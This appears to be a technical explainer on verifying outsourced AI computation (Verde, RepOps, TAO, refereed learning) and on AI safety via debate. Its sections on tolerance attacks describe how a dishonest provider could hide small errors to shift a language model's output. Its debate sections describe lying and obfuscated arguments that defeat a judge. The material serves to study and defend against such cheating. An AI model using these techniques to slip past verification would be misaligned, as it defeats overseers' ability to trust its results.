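Verde, which Arun and colleagues presented in February 2025, makes honest servers produce results that are identical to the last bit. Eight of the nine team members list an affiliation with Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method. The ninth is at New York University and a16z crypto research, the research group of a venture capital firm.

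The client first specifies the job completely:

- the network's initial weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts
- the training data and the number of examples in each training step
- the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights
- the computational graph, which lists the network's operations in a fixed order and shows which results each one uses

A training step runs some examples through the network, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. Verde treats the weights and the optimiser's stored values as the configuration, and a whole training step as one step of the trace.

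Phase 1 uses the checkpoints to find the first training step after which the servers' results differ. Suppose the training takes 8,000 steps, both servers save a checkpoint every 400 steps, and a dishonest server skips adjusting the weights in step 3,217.

1. The servers send the hashes of their 20 checkpoints, which match after step 3,200 and differ after step 3,600.
2. They rerun these 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. The hashes match after step 3,200 and differ after step 3,220.
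3. They rerun these 20 steps and send a hash for each. The hashes match after step 3,216 and differ after step 3,217.

Each server reruns 420 of the 8,000 training steps, just over 5%. It could avoid the reruns by hashing every step the first time, but hashing the weights and optimiser values of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. At that rate, hashing all 8,000 steps would take about 33 hours.

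Phase 2 searches inside step 3,217. Verde extends the computational graph with the operations that calculate the errors and adjust the weights. Each server reruns the step and records each operation's type, its connections, and the hashes of the tensors (arrays of numbers) that go in and come out. It sends the client a hash of each record. The client checks that these hashes produce the Merkle root from phase 1, so a server can't change the computation it committed to earlier. The client then asks both servers for the first record on which they differ.

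If the records differ in the type of operation or its connections, the client compares them with its own copy of the graph. If they differ in an input, the client traces where the input came from. If it came from the agreed checkpoint, only the honest server can provide a Merkle path showing that its version was there. If it came from an earlier operation, the servers already agree on that operation's record, and the client looks up the correct hash in it.

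The client has to compute something only if the servers' records match except for an output. It then obtains the input tensors, checks their hashes and runs the operation itself. In the example, the servers agree that a weight was 0.5 and that the optimiser should subtract 0.02. The honest server reports 0.48 and the dishonest one still reports 0.5, so the client does the subtraction and rejects the dishonest server.

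Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes the client about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the whole model. The largest operation in most language models is a matrix multiplication, which the client can split into smaller multiplications that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. The paper's experiments measure only the servers' arithmetic, not a complete dispute, so the client's workload remains an estimate.

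### Making the arithmetic reproducible

Verde's servers use RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products. RepOps lets a GPU compute different entries in parallel, since they don't affect each other, but adds the products within each entry one at a time. Every GPU then computes (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 and gets 16,777,216. Another order would give a more accurate answer, but the client only needs all honest servers to give the same one.

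Because the order is fixed, every entry also has a single correct series of running totals. A client too weak to recompute a matrix product could therefore use the running-totals method described earlier and check only one multiplication and one addition.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, which used Nvidia's optimised operations. All tests used 32-bit numbers. The table shows how much longer the same work took with RepOps.

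| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

On the 40 GB A100, the smaller model slows down more, partly because it leaves much of the GPU idle when RepOps limits how the sums can be split up. On the T4, the larger model slows down more, which Arun and colleagues attribute to that GPU's smaller memory and slower memory transfers. For large matrix multiplications alone, the slowdown was about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives a figure of under 30%, which doesn't fit these measurements.

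If two servers train the 1-billion-weight model on A100s, together they do 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times the work of one ordinary training run. In the worst case in the table, the factor is 9.5. Both figures are far below the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

Storage may be a bigger burden than it appears from the table. At 4 bytes per weight, 20 checkpoints of the 8-billion-weight model take up 640 gigabytes. A server also needs the optimiser's stored values to restart from a checkpoint. For Adam, the optimiser in these tests, those values take up twice as much space as the weights, which brings the total to about 1.9 terabytes.

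The comparison also leaves out the extra memory and time that 32-bit numbers take. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers instead, but RepOps doesn't support them yet, partly because fewer GPUs follow the standard exactly at that precision. RepOps also guarantees identical results only when each server uses a single GPU, whereas large models need many. Verde therefore shows convincingly that the method works for models that fit on one GPU, but it doesn't yet cover the training runs that would be most expensive to repeat.

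Another way to get identical bits is to calculate with more digits than necessary and then round. Two honest servers usually round to the same number, but they may round in different directions if a result falls close to the boundary between two numbers. In a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, one server records which way it rounded these results, and the other rounds them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, this slows training by only 20–40%, but a model with 1.5 billion weights produces 18 megabytes of records per training step. They also object that nothing guarantees the servers' differences stay within the extra digits.

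### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets servers use their GPUs' normal operations and accepts results that are close enough. Before anyone uses a model, *TAO* runs it on several types of GPU and records how much each operation's results differ. It multiplies the largest differences by three to get a threshold for each operation, then publishes the thresholds with hashes of the model's weights and computation graph.

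One server then runs the model and posts its result. A challenger can rerun the model and start a dispute if the results differ by more than the threshold. The server divides the graph into parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output is too far from its own. They repeat this with that part until a single operation remains, which takes 11 rounds for the language model BERT-large if they divide in two each time.

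In an exact search, a configuration that both servers report must be correct, because one of them is honest. If the search allows a tolerance, the configuration may be slightly wrong, and the next operation starts from it, so small errors could build up. In the three models that Yao and colleagues examined, the differences between honest GPUs showed no systematic growth with depth, but measurements of three models don't prove that errors never build up.

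There are two ways to judge the last operation. The first uses a worst-case bound that follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n 32-bit numbers, the error is at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For 16,777,216 + 1 + 1, the bound is slightly over 2. The results 16,777,216, 16,777,218 and 16,777,220 all pass, although no order of addition gives the last one. A cheater can therefore report a result that no honest server would. For long sums the bound is much too loose, because rounding errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. Yao and colleagues also use a bound that grows with the square root of n and holds with high probability, but in language models even their theoretical bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences.

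The second way is to have a committee rerun the operation and vote on whether the result is within the measured thresholds. These thresholds are much tighter, but the committee must have an honest majority. Settling a dispute by vote therefore loses the main advantage of refereed delegation, which is that one honest server is enough.

In return, TAO's servers run at almost full speed. The settings it requires slowed Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, by 0.3%. RepOps took 98% longer to run a Llama model of the same size. In a TAO dispute, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

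### What a cheater can do within the tolerance

A dishonest server can add a small error to every operation, each within its threshold, and choose the errors so that together they push the model towards a different answer. Yao and colleagues tested this attack with an attacker that knew the model, the input and all the thresholds. They picked other answers at random and measured how often the attacker could make the model give them.

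| Rule for accepting results | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High-probability bounds | 0% | 0% | up to 2.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | up to 58.6% | 0% | up to 12.6% |

No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when the team made them three times as large, and the thresholds caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But the failed attacks are less reassuring for language models, because most of the randomly chosen target words were never close to being the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and, in these tests, picks the word with the highest. The attacker's word typically started about 18 points or more behind the top word, and the attack closed the gap by about 0.8. A lead of 0.8 means that the top word is only about twice as likely as the next, which is common in ordinary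 text. An attack that promoted the runner-up instead of a random word might therefore succeed quite often, and one changed word can alter everything the model writes after it.

Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between words that are nearly tied. This takes the choice away from the server in most cases. The server still has some choice when two words are close to the limit for counting as tied, because an error within the allowed tolerance can decide whether they do.

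A cheater has less room to hide changes when the numbers are more precise. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks parts of a model's work by repeating them in a protected area of the provider's processor. When the provider ran a model in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, honest results differed enough for an attacker to hide harmful changes among them. With 32-bit numbers, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

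Cheating is also harder to detect when honest providers can use more types of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues compare a provider's words with those that a trusted copy of the model picks using the same random seed. More than 98% match exactly, and 300 words or word parts are enough to tell almost perfectly whether the provider has cut the weights to 4 bits to save money. But when honest providers could use either of two types of GPU, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in how randomly one of the models chose its words.

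Rounding differences can also be harmful. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how an adversary who controls the environment a network runs in can flip its predictions for most inputs. A threshold that accepts every rounding difference the floating-point standard allows could therefore let through a deliberate attack.

In training, a cheater can add small errors over thousands of steps. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) limits the total by checking each step with a secret probability of 1/10. For the language model GPT-2, with 95% probability, the errors that the tolerance lets through add up to at most 9.5 on the paper's normalised scale. This bound doesn't by itself show that the errors are harmless.

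Random checks can replace a second server if cheating is frequent. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, where each check has a 1% chance of recognising a false answer. About 3,000 checks are enough to catch the provider with 95% probability, which is few for a service that answers billions of requests. But if a server corrupts one of 1,000 parts of a training run and the client checks 1% of them, the server has a 99% chance of escaping detection. With refereed delegation and exact arithmetic, an honest second server would expose that change.

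### Choosing the better of two models

So far the client has known which program it wanted to run, but it may instead have two finished models and want to know which is more accurate. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues give the example of a researcher with two models that predict how proteins interact. To check a prediction, the researcher has to make the proteins and examine them under an electron microscope, which is expensive. Two servers, at least one of them honest, help the researcher choose between the models.

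Ordinary refereed delegation doesn't directly solve this problem, because the client can only query the models and the correct answer comes from an experiment. There is no execution trace to search and no last step for the client to run. The client also can't read all the models' predictions, because a model with a d-bit input has 2ᵈ possible inputs, each with its own prediction.

Suppose two models answer yes or no on 30-bit inputs, so there are about a billion possible inputs, all equally likely. Model A is wrong on 100 inputs, and model B is wrong on 200 others. The models therefore disagree on 300 inputs, and the probability that a random input is one of them is about one in 3.6 million, which makes random testing impractical.

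The client only needs to test inputs on which the models disagree, because on the rest they are both right or both wrong. There are 300 such inputs, and model B is wrong on two thirds of them. If the client could draw 101 of them at random and learn the correct answers, it would have less than a 1% chance of picking the worse model. But the client has to find these inputs without letting a dishonest server choose only those that favour its preferred model.

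Canetti and colleagues solve this with a protocol that they call certifiable sample. In the example, it works roughly as follows:

1. The client finds out from the servers that the models disagree on 300 inputs.
2. It picks a random number from 1 to 300, say 117.
3. The servers name the 117th of these inputs in numerical order.
4. The client checks that the models disagree on this input and that there are exactly 116 earlier ones.

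The client can't count the inputs itself, so for steps 1 and 4 it uses a second protocol, certifiable sum. Suppose a dishonest server claims there are only 290 disagreements, with 140 in the first half of the inputs and 150 in the second. The honest server knows that each half contains 150 and points to the first. The dishonest server must divide its 140 between two quarters, and at least one of these numbers must be too low. After 30 halvings, a single input remains on which the dishonest server claims the models agree. The client queries both models on that input and finds that they disagree.

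If the original claim is true, an honest server can give true numbers at every halving, and the last check confirms them. The client runs the protocol twice, so each server must defend its own total. The protocol is another binary search, over the possible inputs instead of the steps of a program. It needs no hash function, and the honest server always wins.

Once the client has its sample, it asks both servers for the correct answers. If they disagree on any, the client does one experiment to settle one disagreement, then accepts all the answers of the server that was right. This works because an honest server never gives a wrong answer. The honest server's experiments must therefore give the same results as the client's. If measurements vary between laboratories, an honest server can lose, as it can when GPUs round differently.

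The main theorem covers any known probability distribution over the inputs. With probability at least 1 − β, the client picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. It queries the ground truth once. Its running time and the total communication are, apart from logarithmic factors,

(1 + 1/ε)² · poly(d) · log(1/β),

where poly(d) is some polynomial in d. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this about 84 times as large. With only one server, the client would have to query the ground truth on almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

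A second theorem applies when some errors are worse than others, for example when the models predict a distance. The client samples more often from inputs on which the predictions are far apart, since at least one model must be badly wrong there. The protocol needs similar resources, but the guarantee is weaker, because the chosen model's average error can be up to 3 + ε times that of the better one. Even if one model's average error is twice the other's, the client may pick the worse model.

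The honest server's workload is the main obstacle to using either theorem. To count the disagreements, it may have to query the models on all 2ᵈ inputs, which is possible when d is 30 bits but not when it is 300. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with such a guarantee can avoid this when the servers can only query the models. Even if the servers can read the models' code, an efficient general protocol would solve logical problems that most computer scientists believe take exponential time. The servers can work efficiently in special cases, such as when each model's answer depends on only a few known bits of the input.

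The servers also have much less to do if the client accepts a small fixed error η as well as the factor 1 + ε. The client then draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η random inputs, and the servers run both models on all of them. They need to find the correct answer by experiment for only about 1 + 1/ε² of the inputs on which the models disagree. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that is about 101,000 inputs and 101 experiments, of which the client repeats at most one. If the better model is wrong 5% of the time, the client may get one that is wrong up to 5.6% of the time.

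## How does AI debate build on refereed delegation?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check alone. Two systems argue about a question, and a human judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate works much like refereed delegation and uses the same binary search, but the published record suggests that the two developed separately from common roots.

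### A debate before a human judge

Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. If one debater wins, the other loses. They usually defend opposite answers, but nobody assigns either of them the wrong side, and they may give the same answer.

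In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a full comparison of the two places, because each debater attacks the point where the other's case seems weakest. The debate therefore follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

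AI debate is mainly meant to produce a training signal. The system learns from wins and losses, and after training it can answer questions without a debate. In refereed delegation, by contrast, the client uses the protocol to get the result of a particular computation.

| Refereed delegation | AI debate |
|---|---|
| Client | Human judge |
| Two servers | Two debaters, often copies of the same model |
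| Program and input | Question, with instructions for answering it |
| Execution trace | Complete argument, including every judgement it relies on |
| One program step | One human judgement |
| Assumption that one server is honest | Training that rewards winning |

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, the judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who saw the whole image then chose the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the lying debater had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% when it didn't. Being able to change its claim helped the lying debater because a few pixels are only evidence. It doesn't help a server in a binary search, which ends in a conclusive check.

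Irving and colleagues also describe using bisection to settle the result of a long simulation. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge, as in the refereed games played in public. But the honest debater may need exponential time, which no real AI system has.

### Human judgement as a program step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the honest debater to run in polynomial time but still allow a dishonest one unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a limited amount of work, as in refereed delegation.

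They describe the task as a program with access to an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how. The program can be a plan in ordinary language, and the oracle represents human judgement. To consult the oracle, the debaters predict what a person would say, while the judge asks a person.

Suppose the plan is to go through 1,000 studies and count those without a clear flaw. The configuration is the count so far. Debater A claims that the final count is 640, and debater B disputes this.

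1. A states the count after study 500, which it gives as 310.
2. B says which half contains a mistake, and picks the second.
3. They repeat this with the midpoint of that half. After ten halvings only study 812 remains, where A's count rises from 503 to 504.
4. The judge asks a person whether study 812 has a clear flaw. If it does, A loses, and otherwise A wins.

B has also done the count, so it can pick the half where A's count is wrong, whereas cut-and-choose picks a half by coin toss. If A's total is correct, A can give true counts throughout, and the human judge will confirm A's count for whichever study B leads them to.

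The general theorem covers any yes-or-no question that a program with an oracle can decide in T steps with S bits of memory. The honest debater always wins, and the costs, up to constant factors, are:

- O(T log T) time for an honest debater
- O(S log T) time for the judge
- O(1) oracle queries by the judge.

In the proof, the judge runs one step of the program and makes at most one query. A simple program can handle the configurations, so most of the judge's time doesn't require a human. In the example, a person reads one study instead of 1,000.

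The theorem assumes that honest debaters predict human judgements correctly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate AI systems. It also covers only arguments that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time.

### What replaces the Merkle root

This protocol has no equivalent of the Merkle root. A sends whole configurations, so the judge's work grows with S, as it does in a trace search without hashes.

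A second protocol in the same paper removes the factor S through cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to debate in 2020. The judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate. The protocol has three steps:

1. A writes out the transcript of the whole computation.
2. B names a step that it considers wrong and the parts of the transcript that the step depends on.
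3. The judge reads only those parts and checks the step, asking a person if necessary.

A could change its transcript after B objects. To prevent this, the judge can ask a fresh copy of A for the relevant parts, which for a language model means removing the earlier messages from its context. A copy that hasn't been shown which step is in dispute can't adjust its answer to the dispute. Isolation therefore holds A to one transcript, as a Merkle root would, but without a cryptographic assumption. A client can't do the same with a cloud company, because it can't erase the company's record of earlier messages.

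The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of an oracle question in bits. If the question is a page of text (10,000 bits) and the computation takes a trillion steps, l log T is about 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, no matter how much memory the computation uses.

A can also propose the plan itself. It then writes the plan and a justification for it, and the debate covers both.

### When people give different answers

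People disagree, so a more realistic oracle answers "yes" to each question with some probability. Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that bisection fails here, because a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes. If A claims that a fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, B can't name a single impossible toss.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by having the debaters generate the random outcomes together. They go through all T steps in order:

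1. A states the probability that the answer is "yes", for example 0.75 that a person would find a flaw in a certain study.
2. A and B each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the part after the decimal point, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If this number is at most 0.75, they continue as if the answer were "yes", and otherwise as if it were "no".
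4. B can stop the debate if it thinks A's probability is wrong. The judge then puts this one question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's figure.

The sum is random if either debater chooses its number at random, so A can't arrange 1,000 heads. If B never stops the debate, the judge accepts the outcome.

The judge can only estimate a probability, so A can be slightly wrong at every step without losing. The theorem therefore requires the program to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ.

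A plan with 1,000 questions that returns "yes" only if every answer is "yes" needs a large K. If each answer is "yes" with probability 0.999, the plan returns "yes" about 37% of the time. Raising that probability by 0.001, to 1, raises the plan's probability of returning "yes" by about 0.63, to 1, so K must be greater than 630.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
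|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Random answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

With random answers, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The judge saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For the plan with 1,000 questions, K² is about 400,000, so asking people all the questions directly would be easier.

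Even with a small K, the protocol as written is far from practical. It requires 192d² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K rounded up, which is about 20 million answers for K = 1. The number is constant only in that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The team also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using somewhat different constants.

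### Why the polynomial protocol can't use an oracle

Bisection works with an oracle because the judge only has to carry out the last step. That step can be an addition or a question to a person, as long as the honest debater and the judge get the same result. The model-comparison protocol in *Refereed Learning* also relies on this, because its halving search ends with a query to a function whose code the client can't see.

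The one-round delegation protocol needs a formula for every gate, because the client evaluates layers at points where a gate's inputs are numbers such as 3 and 5 instead of 0 and 1. An AND gate has such a formula, but a person can't judge a study whose description consists of "bits" such as 3 and 5.

The table of human answers does have a low-degree extension, but evaluating it takes too many answers. Suppose that a question consists of two bits, and write h₀₀, h₀₁, h₁₀ and h₁₁ for the answers to the four possible questions. Modulo 17, the value of the extension at (3, 5) is

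8h₀₀ + 7h₀₁ + 5h₁₀ + 15h₁₁.

The client needs all four answers to compute the sum. If the question has 1,000 bits, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. A server could state the sum, but the client couldn't check it.

In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The bisection result relativizes, but the theorem that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this theorem is false for some oracles. They also say that the algebra behind Feige and Kilian's short games, which the one-round delegation protocol builds on, does not relativize.

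*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains a more basic difficulty with using a single prover. If the result depends on all of 1,000 oracle answers, a verifier with one prover has to check each answer, since any of them could be false. A second prover can point to the false one. According to the paper, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers results about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if they relativize.

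### Common ancestors

Debate resembles refereed delegation, but the papers give little evidence that it developed from that work. Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", a training method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI system. They cite a textbook for the link with PSPACE, and their reference list contains no work on refereed games or on delegation.

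The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues cites Feige and Kilian's games and names Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's work on delegating a computation to one server as another influence. The requirement that honest debaters be efficient comes from that work. The paper credits classical proofs about PSPACE for the midpoint search, but it doesn't cite Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, whose protocol had combined this search with efficient competing servers 12 years earlier.

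Later papers on debate do mention their work. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 2013 article in one sentence, as "a similar model", but takes no protocol from it. Canetti and colleagues call the methods and goals of debate "very different" from their own.

The documented influences on debate are therefore single-server delegation and the older theory of competing provers, both of which refereed delegation also draws on. Someone working on debate may have known the refereed delegation protocol without citing it, but the debate papers fully explain where their ideas came from without it.

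### Honesty through training

Debate can't assume that one side is honest, as refereed delegation does, because its purpose is to make AI systems honest. Irving and colleagues rely instead on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, so a system that learns to win also learns to be honest. They say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

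*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions this game without analysing it. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate partly supply that analysis. In their model, the debater with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that wins more than half the time, whatever its opponent does. This resembles paying servers so that honest work earns them the most.

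Canetti and colleagues think refereed protocols often keep their guarantees when both provers act strategically and want opposite outcomes. As evidence, they mention that competing agents use one of the delegation protocols commercially. But those agents dispute exact computations for money, which is an easier case than persuading a person in words.

A good strategy is also useful only if the debaters learn it in training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and get worse at exposing lies for lack of practice, so a debater that starts lying again wins.

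Chen and colleagues doubt both that the two systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. Using two copies of the same model resolves the first concern, but the copies may make the same mistake, as two servers with the same faulty compiler can, and then neither would point it out.

### Arguments without an agreed trace

Unlike a deterministic program, a question in ordinary language doesn't specify the steps that lead to the answer. Two honest debaters may argue for the same answer in different ways, in which case the judge has no pair of traces to compare.

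Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring explicit instructions, or by having A write out its whole argument first. B then looks for a mistake in it and doesn't need an argument of its own. The drawback is how much A has to write. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out that for a large change to a computer program, A would have to document in advance how every piece of the code works and why.

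In the 2018 form of debate, A can give a short argument and expand only the part that B challenges. This takes much less writing, but it gives a dishonest A a new way to cheat.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so its opponent knows the argument contains a mistake but can't find it.

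The standard example is a number x that is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater, A, claims that x is prime. A divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The other debater, B, has to pick a range that contains one. A then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and they repeat the process until one number remains, which the judge can test with a single division.

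To win, B has to find a factor of x, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough. A doesn't know the factors either, but it wins if B picks a wrong range once.

In refereed delegation, the honest server can always find the disputed step, because the trace has no more steps than the program the server has already run. In the example, though, neither debater has gone through the full argument, which has about as many steps as there are numbers below x. This problem also arose in practice, when obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments.

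### Estimating instead of searching

Prover-estimator debate gives B a task it can do without finding the flaw. A, the prover, still splits each claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. A says whether the original claim is true, and B gives the probability that it is.
2. A splits the claim into q subclaims, and B gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
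3. A picks one subclaim and says whether B's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subclaim, down to a depth of d. A person judges the last one.

In each round, A gains points if B's new probabilities contradict its previous one in the direction A predicted, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction. B gains whatever A loses. At the end, the person's answer replaces B's new probabilities.

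In the example with ten ranges, suppose that exactly one contains a factor and that neither debater can tell which. B says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, which is consistent with its view that x is not prime. It considers each equally likely to be the false one, so it gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If A picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, A is right nine times out of ten and gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 each time. The tenth time, it loses 0.9. A's average gain is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

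For a correct argument to succeed, the theorem requires that A can answer every subclaim in its own decomposition. It also requires ρ-stability, which limits how much the conclusion depends on individual subclaims. If each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, it takes 17 mistakes to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, one mistake is enough, so ρ is 50.

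The main theorem has two parts:

- If both conditions hold, each for all but a fraction γ of the questions, A has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any B, on all but a fraction 2γ of the questions.
- For every strategy of A, there is a B that limits A's average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the fraction of questions that A answers correctly and η is a small number chosen in advance.

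The second part needs neither condition, so an obfuscated argument doesn't help A. However, A also loses when its argument is correct but unstable. By a second theorem, if the conditions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches a suitable equilibrium, A answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε can be as small as the conditions allow.

B may consult A's strategy once for each gate of its circuit. The number of gates is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. This is polynomial if q is constant and d grows like log n, but the factors are large. With ten subclaims per split (q = 10), 2^(3q) alone is about a billion.

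The protocol also doesn't help with an ordinary execution trace. The claim that a program ran correctly is true only if both halves ran correctly, so each split has q = 2 and ρ = 2. For a program with 2⁴⁰ steps, d is 40 and A's guaranteed payoff is 1/2⁴¹. B would have to make η even smaller than that, which takes more work than rerunning the program. Prover-estimator debate is for arguments with many independent pieces of evidence, not for the computations that clients usually delegate.

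The first preprint of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-authored the July 2026 version.

### A stronger guarantee and a limit

Even the corrected theorem only guarantees that B wins on average over many questions, and B's strategy depends on A's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

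A splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If B can show that A's conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, A loses immediately. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with that one, so B doesn't need to know where the mistake is.

Suppose A claims that 66 of the 99 studies support its conclusion, but most of the 99 don't. Then at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of A's 66 subclaims are false. If B picks one of the 66 at random, it has about a 1/4 chance of finding a false one. If A claims only 50 supporting studies, B may have to check all 50 to find a false one, so B objects that the argument is too sensitive.

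In general, B can calculate how often to pick each subclaim to have at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With d levels, B leads the judge to a false statement with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/64, so about 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, expose a false claim with 99% probability. With 99 subclaims at every split, checking the whole argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

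In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the best way to split up a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρ^d queries. Treating human judgement as a black box lets debate use bisection, but a protocol would need some knowledge of how people judge to do much better.

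Stability can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A single prover can then convince a verifier that checks a random sample of the answers, using on the order of 1/ε oracle queries. The exchange takes a constant number of rounds if soundness may depend on a cryptographic assumption. Unlike in a recursive debate, the parties have to fix the whole computation at the start. Random samples are not enough if a fixed computation's result depends on every answer, but two debaters can still settle the result by bisection with one human judgement, provided that the honest one can carry out the whole computation.
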